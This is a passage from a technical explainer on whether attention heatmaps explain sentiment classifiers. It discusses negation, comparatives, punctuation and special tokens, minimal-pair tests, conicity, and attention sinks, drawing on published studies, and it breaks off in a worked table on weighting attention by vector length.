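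The distance is also absolute, so it doesn't distinguish left from right. In both "pizza beats pasta" and "pasta beats pizza", "beats" is one step from "pizza" and "pasta" is two steps away. The factors are 2/3 and 1/3 in both sentences, so the earlier proof applies and the network must produce the same output. Tang and colleagues tried four ways of encoding position, and all four have this limit because they use absolute distance.

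### Why a weighted average struggles with "never"

There is a similar limit for negation, at least with one hop and no distance. Let $c$ be the part of the output layer's score that does not come from the weighted sum. This part is constant for a given aspect. Because the attention weights sum to 1, the score can be written as

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, w^\top m_i + c = \frac{\sum_i e^{g_i}\,(w^\top m_i + c)}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

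The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the numerator determines the predicted sentiment. The numerator is a sum in which each word contributes a fixed number, regardless of the other words.

The network cannot classify all four of these short reviews correctly when the aspect is "dinner": "dinner is good", "dinner is disappointing", "dinner is never good" and "dinner is never disappointing". The number for "never" would have to be negative to make the sum negative with "good", but positive to make the sum positive with "disappointing".

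Later hops can in principle avoid this, because their weights depend on the output of the earlier hops. Tang and colleagues knew that a single weighted average was too weak for negation and hoped that stacking several would help, but the error on "never disappointing" shows that stacking was not always enough.

Recurrent networks and transformers have neither limit, since they use word order and can change what a hidden state contains. They can therefore get such sentences right, but testing is needed to show whether they do.

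### Colour on "between"

*Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification* (Feng, Lin and Ma, 2023) shows a heatmap for a sentence from the SST test set that the model misclassifies. The model gives large weights to "between" and other common words, but little weight to "romantic" and "doesn't". The paper attributes this to the attention mechanism favouring frequent words, and proposes a way to retrain it.

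Their method first measures how much noise each word can tolerate. It adds random noise of size $\sigma_i$ to the vector of word $i$ and adjusts all the sizes together to minimise

$$\|\tilde h - h\|^2 + \|\tilde y - y\|^2 - \lambda \sum_i \log \sigma_i$$

Here $h$ is the vector that the model uses for classification, $y$ is its prediction, and a tilde marks the same quantities after noise is added. The first two terms keep the model's behaviour unchanged, while the last rewards more noise. A word counts as important if only a little noise can be added to it before the model's behaviour changes. The method then turns each $\sigma_i$ into a target attention weight by applying a softmax to $1 - \sigma_i/\max_j \sigma_j$, and retrains the model with a penalty for attention that differs from the targets.

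After retraining, "romantic" and "doesn't" got more weight, "between" got less, and the prediction was correct. The accuracy of a recurrent classifier with attention rose from 83.42 to 85.72 per cent on SST, and its average over seven datasets rose from 82.20 to 83.65. BERT's accuracy on SST rose less, from 91.71 to 92.20.

These results show that the extra training helps, but not that the attention on "between" caused the original error. Retraining changes all of the model's parameters, so the new prediction may be right for other reasons. The hidden state at "between" may also have carried information from neighbouring words. The target weights come from the model's sensitivity to each word, so if "doesn't" received a high target in the training sentences, the original model was already sensitive to it there, even if it looked pale on the heatmap.

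The target maps are also fairly even. The softmax inputs are between 0 and 1, so no target can be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times another. In a 19-word sentence, the largest possible target is about 0.13, compared with an even share of 0.05. A retrained model that follows its targets closely will therefore have pale maps, even for sentences with one decisive word.

Two other examples in the paper contain "but". The original model gave the word little weight and misclassified both sentences. After retraining, it gave "but" more weight and classified both correctly. Feng and colleagues think a model should give such conjunctions more weight. That may be right for some models, but a classifier could also store the contrast in the hidden states of the second clause and classify the sentence correctly while giving "but" almost no weight.

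Another of their maps covers a negative test sentence that uses "better" and "free" ironically. The model gives these two words the most weight, gives little to "leave", and predicts positive. Most training sentences that contain either word are labeled positive. Here the map does suggest a plausible cause of the error, which one could test by deleting the two words.

### Minimal pairs

A more direct way to test whether a classifier can handle these words is to change one and see what happens to the prediction. The 2017 competition Build It Break It did this systematically. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao et al., 2017) describes how some teams built sentiment classifiers for film reviews and others tried to break them with minimal pairs, each consisting of a real sentence and a slightly edited version of it. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence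 right and the other wrong.

One of the breaking teams was Mahler, Cheung and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking NLP*. Their 99 pairs broke the six systems 72.6 per cent of the time on average. These four pairs are among the more effective ones:

| Original | Edited | Right labels | Systems wrong on the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "made me laugh harder than any movie I've seen this year" | "less" replaces "harder" | positive, negative | 6 of 6 |
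| "just too dumb to make the grade" | "just dumb enough to make the grade" | negative, positive | 5 of 6 |
| "has not quite brought it off" | "has quite brought it off" | negative, positive | 4 of 6 |
| "right on the money, but the execution never quite filled me with holiday cheer" | the two clauses in reverse order | negative, positive | 4 of 6 |

One of the pairs that failed to break any system changed "This is one of the worst movies of the year" to "This is not one of the worst movies of the year". Mahler and colleagues counted both versions as negative, and every system classified them that way. The researchers suspect that the systems may simply have picked up on words like "worst". A right answer on a negated sentence is weak evidence that a system handles negation if ignoring the negator would give the same answer.

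The team chose its examples to be difficult and did not check how natural they sounded, so 72.6 per cent is not an error rate for ordinary reviews. The six systems were convolutional networks, a network that follows sentence grammar, and classifiers based on short word sequences. None used attention, so the pairs show which constructions were hard at the time but are not evidence about heatmaps.

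*Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (2019) started from natural errors instead. It trained four classifiers, including BERT and a recurrent network, on six English datasets and collected the test sentences that all four got wrong. After sentences with faulty labels were removed, annotators tagged the remaining 836 for 18 phenomena. Of these, 97 involved negation and 68 involved a comparison. Another 185 expressed mixed sentiment, and nearly a third of those had a "but" clause.

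The study then tested two versions of BERT on these sentences, one trained only on labelled SST sentences and the other also on labelled phrases from within them. Phrase labels raised accuracy on negation from 23.9 to 38.6 per cent, but on comparisons only from 11.7 to 13.3 per cent, a difference of about one sentence. The scores are low partly because the collection consists of sentences that a BERT model had already got wrong. The difference between the two gains is more informative, and suggests that labelled phrases such as "not good" teach a model something about negation but that it needs something else to handle comparisons.

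The study also examined 100 negated sentences that classifiers got right and 100 they got wrong. The average distance from the negator to the sentiment word was almost the same, 2.5 words compared with 2.7, so distance alone is unlikely to explain errors like the one on the Pigalle review. The groups differed much more in whether the negator applied to the sentiment word. It did not in 80 per cent of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 25 per cent of the others. The classifiers seem to have learned to ignore most negators, which usually gives the right result. A pale "not" on a heatmap could reflect this, and the prediction may well still be right.

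In *Pragmatic Perspective on Assessing Implicit Meaning Interpretation in Sentiment Analysis Models*, Mustafin (2025) gave four transformers trained for sentiment analysis six sentences with "barely louder than", and the same six with the compared items swapped. "The car engine is barely louder than a fridge" praises the engine, while "The fridge is barely louder than a car engine" is harsh criticism of the fridge. All four models labelled both sentences negative. Across all 12 sentences, 43 of the 48 labels were negative, five were neutral and none was positive, although Mustafin intended four of the sentences as praise. These models can represent word order, so the proof about pizza and pasta doesn't apply to them, but they behaved much as if it did on these sentences. Mustafin stresses that the experiment is only an illustration, and some of the sentences are odd enough that people might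 disagree about them too.

### Negation in current language models

Large language models still make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked models ordinary questions and then negated versions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". When the models had answered the ordinary question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer to the negated version in 48.0 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3 per cent. In the remaining cases, the models repeated the answer that the negation had ruled out. The more confident the open models in the study were of the original answer, the more often they repeated it.

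Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, found a similar weakness in six open models, using prompts like "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the right continuation in 92 to 97 per cent of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated ones. In at least 95 per cent of the pairs, the negator shifted the probabilities in the right direction, but often not far enough to make the models prefer the right continuation.

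The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy depending on whether a statement uses a negative prefix or the word "not", even when the meaning is the same. A model may therefore handle "unconvincing" but fail on "not convincing", or the reverse.

None of these tests measures sentiment classification, which is probably easier because a review usually contains several clues and a classifier only has to choose between a few labels. The closest evidence on sentiment is the study of French reviews mentioned at the start. In that study, the commercial models made fairly few errors on positive reviews, and most of these were on reviews with a word such as "mais" or "problème", as one would expect.

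### One word, opposite content

In a transformer, the vector at a word's position changes from layer to layer. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) tracks this change for negated words in the small version of GPT-2. It uses a "sentiment direction" in the model's vector space, along which positive and negative text separate. How far a vector lies along this direction measures the sentiment stored at that position.

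In "You never fail. Don't doubt it. I am not uncertain", the vectors at "fail", "doubt" and "uncertain" start on the negative side of the sentiment direction and move to the positive side after a few layers. Tigges and colleagues repeated the measurement on 27 examples of negation, comparing layer 1 with layer 10. Between 21 and 27 of the negated words (78 to 100 per cent) changed sign, depending on which of five methods they used to find the direction.

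The same colour on "doubt" can therefore mean opposite things. A head that gives the word a weight of 0.4 in an early layer picks up something negative, while one that gives it the same weight near the last layer picks up something closer to "don't doubt". Readers can't tell the two apart unless the caption names the layer.

They also traced part of how the model processes "I would not hesitate". One early head attends from "hesitate" back to "not", but does not attend to "always" in "I would always hesitate". A neuron in a later layer then becomes active on "hesitate" only if it follows a negation, and another becomes active on "but" after "not bad". These are single examples, and 27 sentences is a small sample, but they show how a negator can affect a prediction without receiving much attention from the position where the model makes it.

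The newer studies found something similar in larger models. In Llama 3.1, Zhou and colleagues could detect the negation at the position of the negated word by layer 4, and attention around layer 14 then carried the combined meaning to the end of the prompt. Yoon and colleagues found that the direct route from the negator to the final position accounted for only about 1.3 per cent of the negation's effect, and that most of the effect arrived through other words. A heatmap of the final position could therefore show very little attention to "not" even in a sentence where it decided the answer.

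Using the last layer for a heatmap may make it more misleading. When Zhou and colleagues stopped the later layers from collecting information from other positions, Llama's accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50.5 to 67.8 per cent. Attention in those layers had been pushing the model towards the answer that would have been right without "not". Even a faithful heatmap of those layers could therefore show mainly the source of the mistake.

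GPT-2 and similar models process each token without access to later ones. They can reverse the sentiment of "doubt" at that word when it follows "don't", but in "Good? Hardly." the negation comes after "good", so the model has to store the reversal at "hardly" or later. In an encoder such as BERT, the reversal could appear at either word.

### Checking a sentence by editing it

A single map of a sentence with a comparative, a negator or a contrast word leaves too many possibilities open. Editing the sentence and comparing the two predictions and the two maps narrows them down:

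| Edit | Original | Edited | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the compared items | the pizza is better than the pasta | the pasta is better than the pizza | on the pizza: positive, then negative |
| Delete the negator | dinner here is never disappointing | dinner here is disappointing | positive, then negative |
| Reverse the clauses | the plot is slow, but the acting is superb | the acting is superb, but the plot is slow | on the whole film: more positive, then less |

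Reversing the clauses of a sentence tests whether an aspect classifier is stable. Huang and colleagues print attention maps for "the appetizers are ok, but the service is slow", and the maps highlight the right words for each aspect. Putting the service first should not change either prediction, because "but" only affects which opinion weighs more overall.

For edits that should reverse the verdict, there are four possible outcomes:

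| | Map stays much the same | Map changes clearly |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict reverses** | The model stores the reversal in its hidden states, where the map cannot show it. | The weights respond to the edit, and an erasure test can show whether that matters. |
| **Verdict stays the same** | The model probably ignores the construction. | The weights respond, but not in a way that corrects the verdict. |

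The top left outcome is easy to overlook because the classifier works and its map may look sensible. But nearly the same map accompanies the opposite label, so the colours can't explain either label. It is also useful to record the output layer's score, because a negator may change the score a lot without changing the label, as in the models of Zhou and colleagues.

Deleting a word changes the other words' attention weights even if their scores before the softmax stay the same, because the weights must still sum to 1. If "never" has a weight of 0.2 and "disappointing" has 0.4, removing "never" raises "disappointing" to 0.5 when the remaining scores are unchanged. Dividing the remaining original weights by 0.8 before comparing the heatmaps corrects for this.

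It also helps to include an edit that preserves the meaning. "The pasta is worse than the pizza" means the same for the pizza as "the pizza is better than the pasta", so a classifier that reverses its prediction about the pizza is responding to the word "worse" or to the new order. A person should label each edited sentence before the model does, since removing a negator does not always reverse the sentiment. For example, removing "not" from "not one of the worst movies of the year" leaves a negative phrase, but the original was not a recommendation either.

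## Punctuation in recurrent classifiers

Full stops and commas express even less sentiment than "than" or "but", yet they are sometimes the darkest tokens on a heatmap. A classifier may put much of its attention on a full stop that could be removed without changing the review's meaning. It may also miss a comma that does change the meaning. The first problem is easier to notice because the heatmap shows the heavy weight but doesn't show that a comma was missed.

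Researchers have measured both problems in recurrent classifiers, which some people still build. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) uses one for computer game reviews and presents its attention step as a way to emphasise informative words and make the model easier to interpret.

### How much attention the marks get

Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs with attention on four sets of reviews and on several other tasks. They labelled every token with its part of speech and added up the attention that each category received over the whole test set. Punctuation got far more than its share on Yelp, on Amazon and on a set of question pairs from the website Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same:

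| Dataset | Punctuation's share of tokens | Punctuation's share of attention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 11.0% | 28.6% | 2.6 |
| Amazon | 10.5% | 34.0% | 3.2 |
| Quora | 11.6% | 23.0% | 2.0 |

Punctuation received a third of the Amazon network's attention, compared with about a tenth if every token had been given the same weight. The average punctuation mark therefore had more than four times the weight of the average word.

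### Conicity

Mohankumar and colleagues suspected that the hidden states in these networks were too similar for the weights to mean much. They measured the similarity with conicity, which is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all the hidden states in the text:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos(h_i, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_j$$

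The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The invented example "dull but charming" from the start has three hidden states with a mean of (0.53, 0.27):

| Word | Hidden state | Cosine with the mean | $w^\top h_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.80 | −0.8 |
| but | (0.5, 0.3) | 1.00 | +0.8 |
| charming | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.94 | +3.2 |

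The conicity is the average of the three cosines, 0.91.

Even random vectors have a conicity above 0, because each of them is part of the mean. If $m$ vectors of length 1 are all at right angles to each other, their mean has length $1/\sqrt m$ and each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt m$ with it. That gives 0.23 for a sentence of 19 words and 0.07 for a review of 179. Mohankumar and colleagues calculated this baseline for each dataset:

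| Dataset | Conicity of the LSTM | Conicity of random directions |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Amazon | 0.50 | 0.13 |

The hidden states are much more alike than random vectors, but they are not identical. For vectors of equal length, the average cosine between pairs is the square of the conicity, or about 0.25 for Amazon and 0.48 for IMDB. Two typical hidden states in an Amazon review would then be about 75 degrees apart.

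A high conicity also doesn't guarantee that the weights are irrelevant. Their effect on the verdict depends on how much $w^\top h_t$ varies, which conicity doesn't measure. In "dull but charming", the conicity is 0.91, yet moving all the attention from "charming" to "dull" would change the verdict from positive to negative. It is best to treat high conicity as a warning sign and then check the values of $w^\top h_t$.

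Conicity also doesn't explain why attention goes to punctuation in particular. If all the hidden states were the same, attending to a full stop would be no better or worse than attending to any other token. Of the three datasets in the first table, Amazon has the lowest conicity and the largest share of attention on punctuation, while Quora has the highest conicity (0.59) and the smallest share. Three datasets are too few to establish a trend, but something besides the similarity of hidden states must be drawing attention to punctuation.

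### The full stop as a summary

Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden states may summarise the context instead of describing their own words. Their LSTM reads from left to right, so the hidden state at "The" holds one word, while the hidden state at the end of the sentence can hold the sentiment of everything before it. Attending to full stops would then collect one summary per sentence, which is a sensible way to classify a review. The map would still look absurd to a reader who thinks the colour refers to the full stop itself.

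They offer this only as a possible explanation and did not test it. If it is right, we would expect similar hidden states, but states can be similar without containing a good summary.

This is close to the suspicion that Tang and colleagues had about their recurrent aspect classifier. They wrote that its attention step was selecting "mixed semantics" and called this a weird way to focus on parts of a sentence. The accuracy figures, in per cent, make their point better if one also looks at what attention did for plain word vectors:

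| Classifier | Laptop reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, no attention | 68.13 | 75.63 |
| Recurrent, with attention | 66.24 | 74.31 |
| Word vectors, equal weights | 61.22 | 71.33 |
| Word vectors, one hop of attention | 67.66 | 76.10 |

With attention, the recurrent classifier got about 12 fewer of the 638 laptop examples right and about 15 fewer of the 1,120 restaurant examples, which could be chance. With word vectors, attention raised accuracy by 6.4 points on laptops and 4.8 on restaurants. Attention therefore seems much more useful when each vector stands for one word. The comparison isn't quite even, because the recurrent classifier without attention already had a summary in its last hidden state and so had less to gain.

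In the network that works on word vectors, an exclamation mark has the same vector in every sentence, unless the network uses distance. Even then, the vector contains no information about the other words, so the weight of 0.19 that an exclamation mark received in an earlier example can't be attention to a summary of them.

There is also a theoretical reason to suspect the recurrent unit. Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, worked out how training changes the scores before the softmax in a simple classifier with attention over word vectors. They assumed a balanced dataset in which every word is typical of positive texts, typical of negative texts or equally common in both. Words typical of one label tend to end up with higher scores than words common to both, provided that the constant by which the network divides its scores is neither too small nor too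 large. Full stops are common in both kinds of review, so by this analysis they should be pale. If they are dark in a recurrent classifier, the likely reason is that their hidden states contain something from the surrounding words. (Exclamation marks are a less clear case, since they may be more common in one kind of review.)

### Retraining the network to keep its states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of making the hidden states less alike. The Orthogonal LSTM changes the recurrent unit itself. It takes each new state $\hat h_t$ and removes the part that points in the same direction as the sum $s_t$ of the earlier states:

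$$h_t = \hat h_t - \frac{\hat h_t^\top s_t}{s_t^\top s_t}\, s_t$$

The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary recurrent unit but adds a penalty for conicity during training. For the review datasets, the penalty is 0.5 times the conicity. The network can still make its states similar if this helps enough with the classification. Most of the published comparisons are between the Diversity LSTM and an ordinary one:

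| Measure | SST | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary LSTM | 81.79 | 89.49 | 95.60 | 93.73 |
| Accuracy, Diversity LSTM | 79.95 | 88.54 | 95.40 | 92.90 |
| Accuracy, attention without context | 80.05 | 88.29 | 92.85 | 87.88 |
| Conicity, Diversity LSTM | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with gradients, ordinary LSTM | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Correlation with gradients, Diversity LSTM | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

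The penalty lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points. On Yelp and Amazon, the Diversity LSTM kept most of the advantage of using context. On the two film datasets, it did about as well as a network without context, so someone who wants a readable heatmap of film reviews might do better to leave out the recurrent unit.

Punctuation's share of attention fell from 28.6 to 3.1 per cent on Yelp and from 23.0 to 3.4 per cent on Quora. On Amazon it fell from 34.0 to 13.8 per cent, which is still more than punctuation's share of the tokens. Averaged over the four review datasets, the share of attention on adjectives rose by about half.

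The table's correlations with gradients are Pearson correlations, which depend mostly on large values, so the many tiny weights affect them less than they affect Kendall's τ. After retraining, attention agreed better with gradients on all four datasets, though part of this improvement may follow by construction, as it did for the models without context.

To find the words that each network needed, they also trained a separate model to select a short set of words from which the classifier could still predict the label, with accuracy within 5 per cent of that on the full text. On Yelp, the share of attention on the selected words rose from 44 to 57 per cent after retraining, even though the set shrank slightly, from 17 to 16 per cent of the text. On Amazon, the share rose from 35 to 40 per cent, but the set grew from 16 to 24 per cent of the text, so attention on the selected words fell from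 2.1 to 1.7 times what an even spread would give them. Retraining seems to have worked less well on Amazon, which is consistent with the amount of attention that remained on punctuation there.

Predictions also generally became more sensitive to shuffled weights and to the removal of the highest-weighted hidden states. This is better evidence of faithfulness than the tidier maps, because it comes from changing the calculation and measuring the result.

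Fifteen computer science graduates compared heatmaps from the two networks on 200 texts from each of four datasets. They saw the text, both maps and both predictions. Three people judged each text, and the majority decided. On Yelp, they preferred the Diversity LSTM's map in 72.3 per cent of cases overall. They chose it in 64.9 per cent of cases when asked which map highlighted all the necessary words, and in 89.5 per cent when asked which highlighted only important words. The gap between the last two figures makes sense if the main improvement was less colour on irrelevant tokens such as punctuation.

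The graduates could judge only plausibility, because they had no way to tell how either network had reached its prediction. The Diversity LSTM is also a different network from the original, so if a company uses an ordinary LSTM, a clean map from a retrained copy doesn't explain the decisions the original has already made.

### Other reasons for a dark full stop

A full stop can also get a large weight because the sentence has no words more relevant to the classification. In *Detecting Sexual Content at the Sentence Level in First Millennium Latin Texts*, Clérice (2023) trained classifiers to find sentences with sexual content. The preferred model was a recurrent network with the attention mechanism of Yang and colleagues. In sentences with sexual content, the relevant words generally had high attention weights. In the other sentences, 48.3 per cent of question marks, 35.6 per cent of full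 stops, 27 per cent of exclamation marks and 22.3 per cent of semicolons had the highest weight in their sentence.

Clérice guesses that attention falls back on punctuation because punctuation appears in both kinds of sentence and so has little or no meaning. This is plausible, since the weights have to sum to 1 even if no word is relevant. But it may not carry over well to sentiment, because a Latin sentence belongs to the negative class if it lacks sexual content, whereas a negative review normally contains some criticism. The explanation fits a review sentence like "We went on a Tuesday." better than a complaint. Clérice did not test it, and the hidden states at the Latin full stops may also have held summaries.

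Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, propose another reason for large weights on commas and full stops. The weights can carry information to the next part of the network, which they call a combinatorial shortcut. In an invented example, suppose $w^\top h_t$ is always +3 at a comma and −3 at a full stop. If the attention step puts most of its weight on the comma in positive reviews and on the full stop in negative ones, the output layer gets the right answer from two marks unrelated to the sentiment. The attention step could assign the weights this way by using sentiment information from parts of the hidden states that don't affect $w^\top h_t$. Bai and colleagues designed an experiment to show that such shortcuts occur and found two ways to reduce them.

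In the invented example, moving the attention weights would change the prediction, so the heatmap would pass a shuffling test. It would still mislead anyone who used it to find the words responsible for the prediction.

### When a comma changes the meaning

A network can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a mark it should use. For example, a comma turns the praise "No improvements needed" into the complaint "No, improvements needed." Karami, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Let's Eat Grandma* that sentiment models make too little of such differences. They gave each model the same texts with and without punctuation and calculated the cosine between the two vectors for each text. The lowest cosines were around 0.9 for BERT and for a recurrent network with attention.

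Removing punctuation hardly changed the accuracy (in per cent) of these models either:

| Model | Input | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent with attention | without punctuation | 88.8 | 70.0 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Recurrent with attention | with punctuation | 88.2 | 70.5 | 88.1 | 84.8 |
| BERT | without punctuation | 92.3 | 71.6 | 91.7 | 90.6 |
| BERT | with punctuation | 92.1 | 71.5 | 91.7 | 90.6 |

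One example from Karami and colleagues is "When the plot kicks in, the film loses credibility." Without the comma, a reader may first take "kicks in the film" as a unit and have to start again. The vectors for the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.94 in the recurrent network and 0.96 in BERT, and Karami and colleagues count this as a failure to distinguish them. But "loses credibility" is a criticism in both versions, so a sentiment classifier should give them the same label, and it isn't obvious that their vectors should differ much.

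Whether a cosine of 0.94 is high depends on how close such vectors usually are, and Karami and colleagues provide a partial comparison. Removing the punctuation gave cosines of 0.97 to 0.99 in six sentences where it didn't affect the meaning, and 0.94 to 0.99 in six where it did, including the one about the plot. For the recurrent network, the averages are 0.985 and 0.968, so the average distance from a perfect match was about twice as large when the meaning changed. A dozen chosen sentences are limited evidence, and several of those whose meaning changed are short, so the missing marks were a larger part of the text. Still, the numbers don't suggest that the network ignored the difference completely.

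The paper doesn't report the cosine between unrelated reviews, such as one that praises a film and one that attacks it, which would be a more useful baseline. If those cosines are also around 0.9, then 0.94 for two versions of one sentence isn't especially high.

Very similar vectors can produce opposite predictions. Suppose the vector is (10, 1) with the comma and (10, −1) without it. Their cosine is 0.98 because both have the same large first number. If the output layer multiplies the first number by 0 and the second by 3, the scores are +3 and −3, and the probability of positive sentiment falls from 0.95 to 0.05. High cosines therefore don't prove that a classifier is insensitive to punctuation. A more direct test would compare the output scores for pairs like the two about improvements, in which the comma changes the correct label.

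The accuracy figures are stronger evidence, but they show only that these models can classify most reviews about equally well without punctuation. A model might still use commas when they are available and rely on other clues when they aren't. Sentences whose sentiment depends on a comma may also be so rare that getting all of them wrong would barely affect average accuracy.

Karami and colleagues improved the models by adding information about each sentence's grammatical structure. The accuracy of the recurrent network with attention rose by 3.2 to 4.8 points, and the cosine for the sentence about the plot fell to 0.48. Karami and colleagues attribute the improvement to better use of punctuation, but the added component encodes the grammar of the whole sentence. Without results for the improved model on texts without punctuation, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from punctuation.

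On Yelp reviews, punctuation received more than a quarter of the attention in the LSTM of Mohankumar and colleagues, while the accuracy of Karami and colleagues' recurrent network differed by only 0.2 points with and without punctuation. The networks and samples differ, so the two results don't describe one model, but they are compatible. If a full stop serves as a place to store the sentiment of a sentence, a network can attend to it heavily and still do just as well when punctuation is removed and the sentiment has to be stored at the last word instead.

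### Telling a summary from noise

To find out what a dark full stop contributes, one can pass its hidden state through the output layer alone. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, use this method for every position in a text. Applying $\sigma$ to $w^\top h_t + b_o$ gives the probability that the network would predict if position $t$ had all the attention. This number by itself isn't enough, because a full stop might lean negative in every text. One should therefore repeat the calculation with different words before the same mark. These invented results are for "The soup was cold." and "The soup was superb.":

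| What the full stop holds | Weight, "cold" | Weight, "superb" | Probability of positive from the full stop alone, "cold" | Probability of positive from the full stop alone, "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A fixed value used as a shortcut | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

If the full stop's state summarizes the sentence, the probability computed from that state alone follows the sentence's sentiment. If the state holds only noise, that probability stays near 0.5, and attention on the full stop only makes the model's prediction less confident. For example, if the other states average a score of +3 and the full stop has a score of 0, an attention weight of 0.60 on the full stop reduces the total score from +3 to +1.2 and the predicted probability from 0.95 to 0.77. If the model has learned a shortcut, the full stop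 always leans negative and only its attention weight changes.

The other positions need the same check. In one SST sentence that Tutek and Šnajder plot, the hidden states at most words, each used alone, gave nearly the same probability as the whole sentence. If that is true of a review whose heatmap shows a dark full stop, the states at "the" and "was" hold a summary of the review too. The colour then shows only which of many copies the attention step used, and setting the weight on the full stop to zero would change the prediction little. Most networks are probably less extreme than that example. Over correctly classified texts, the average state gave the right label a probability of 0.71 on SST and 0.63 on IMDB, where 0.5 would be neutral.

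None of this shows whether the mark itself matters. Testing that means deleting it from the text, as with words. Deleting a full stop whose hidden state only summarises the preceding text would probably leave the prediction almost unchanged. If deleting the comma from "No, improvements needed" reverses the prediction, the comma matters, even if its attention weight is low. Replacing the comma with a dash is a useful control because it changes the token but keeps the meaning.

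Tutek and Šnajder also reduced the copying by penalising the distance between each hidden state and the vector of its own word during training. The average probability from single states fell to 0.59 on SST and 0.53 on IMDB, while the F1 score fell only from 84.2 to 83.5 on SST and from 88.3 to 87.1 on IMDB. The attention weights also mattered more, as shuffling them lowered the F1 score on SST by 18.0 points with the penalty, compared with 5.0 points without it.

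Adding layers to the ordinary network had the opposite effect. Shuffling the weights lowered the F1 score on IMDB by 13.4 points with one recurrent layer, 3.8 points with two and 1.4 points with three. These results, which Tutek and Šnajder call preliminary, suggest that a map of the final attention step becomes less informative as more layers before it mix information from different words.

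## Punctuation and special tokens in transformers

The darkest token on a transformer's attention map is often a special token added to the reviewer's text. BERT puts a classification token before every text and a separator token after it, and many generative models begin with a start token. Together with full stops and commas, these tokens can receive most of the attention, leaving little for words like "dull" or "superb".

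Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, measured attention in BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most of them 128 tokens long. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separator token, which occurs twice in each passage and would have received about 1.6 per cent if attention were spread evenly. Some heads in the early layers favoured the classification token, and some in the last layers favoured full stops and commas. Clark and colleagues examined BERT before any training on sentiment. Newer models show much the same pattern. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80 per cent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start token.

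Clark and colleagues suspected that attention to BERT's separator token works as a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. They also considered whether the separator collects information about the whole passage, much as a full stop that is dark in a recurrent classifier's heatmap may hold a summary of its sentence. If it did, the heads that update the separator's vector should attend widely over the passage, but they put more than 90 per cent of their attention on the two separators. Heads with a recognisable function also seemed to attend to the separator when that function didn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and for words that aren't nouns it mostly attends to the separator. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to the separator were very small, so small changes in that attention would hardly have affected BERT's output.

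### Weight that has to go somewhere

*Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "attention sink" for a token that receives a lot of attention even though its content matters little. The paper attributes this to the softmax function, whose weights must sum to 1, so an attention head cannot ignore every token. Given 20 equally irrelevant tokens, the head gives each a weight of 0.05 and passes on the average of their vectors, even if that average is useless.

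A head can avoid this if one token has almost nothing to pass on. Before adding up the vectors $x_j$, a transformer head transforms each of them:

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Training sets $W^V$, $b^V$ and $W^O$. The vector in brackets is the value vector, and $f(x)$ is what the head adds up. The residual connection then adds $y_i$ to the vector already at position $i$. If $f(x_j)$ is close to zero for the separator, a head can put 0.95 of its attention weight there and leave the vector at position $i$ almost unchanged.

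Barbero and colleagues show a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. The apostrophe has the largest value vector of those they plot for this head, and the start token has the smallest.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token with a large attention weight but a small contribution, and an ordinary attention map shows only the weight.

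### Weighting attention by vector size

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, suggested measuring the length of the whole term, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. An invented example of one head processing the text "A dull film." shows how much this can change a heatmap. The weights are the ones the head uses to update the classification token.

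| Token | Attention weight | Length of $f(x)$ | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| classification token | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 4% |
| a | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 4% |
| dull | 0.15 | 6.0 | 0.90 | 63% |
| film | 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.20 | 14% |
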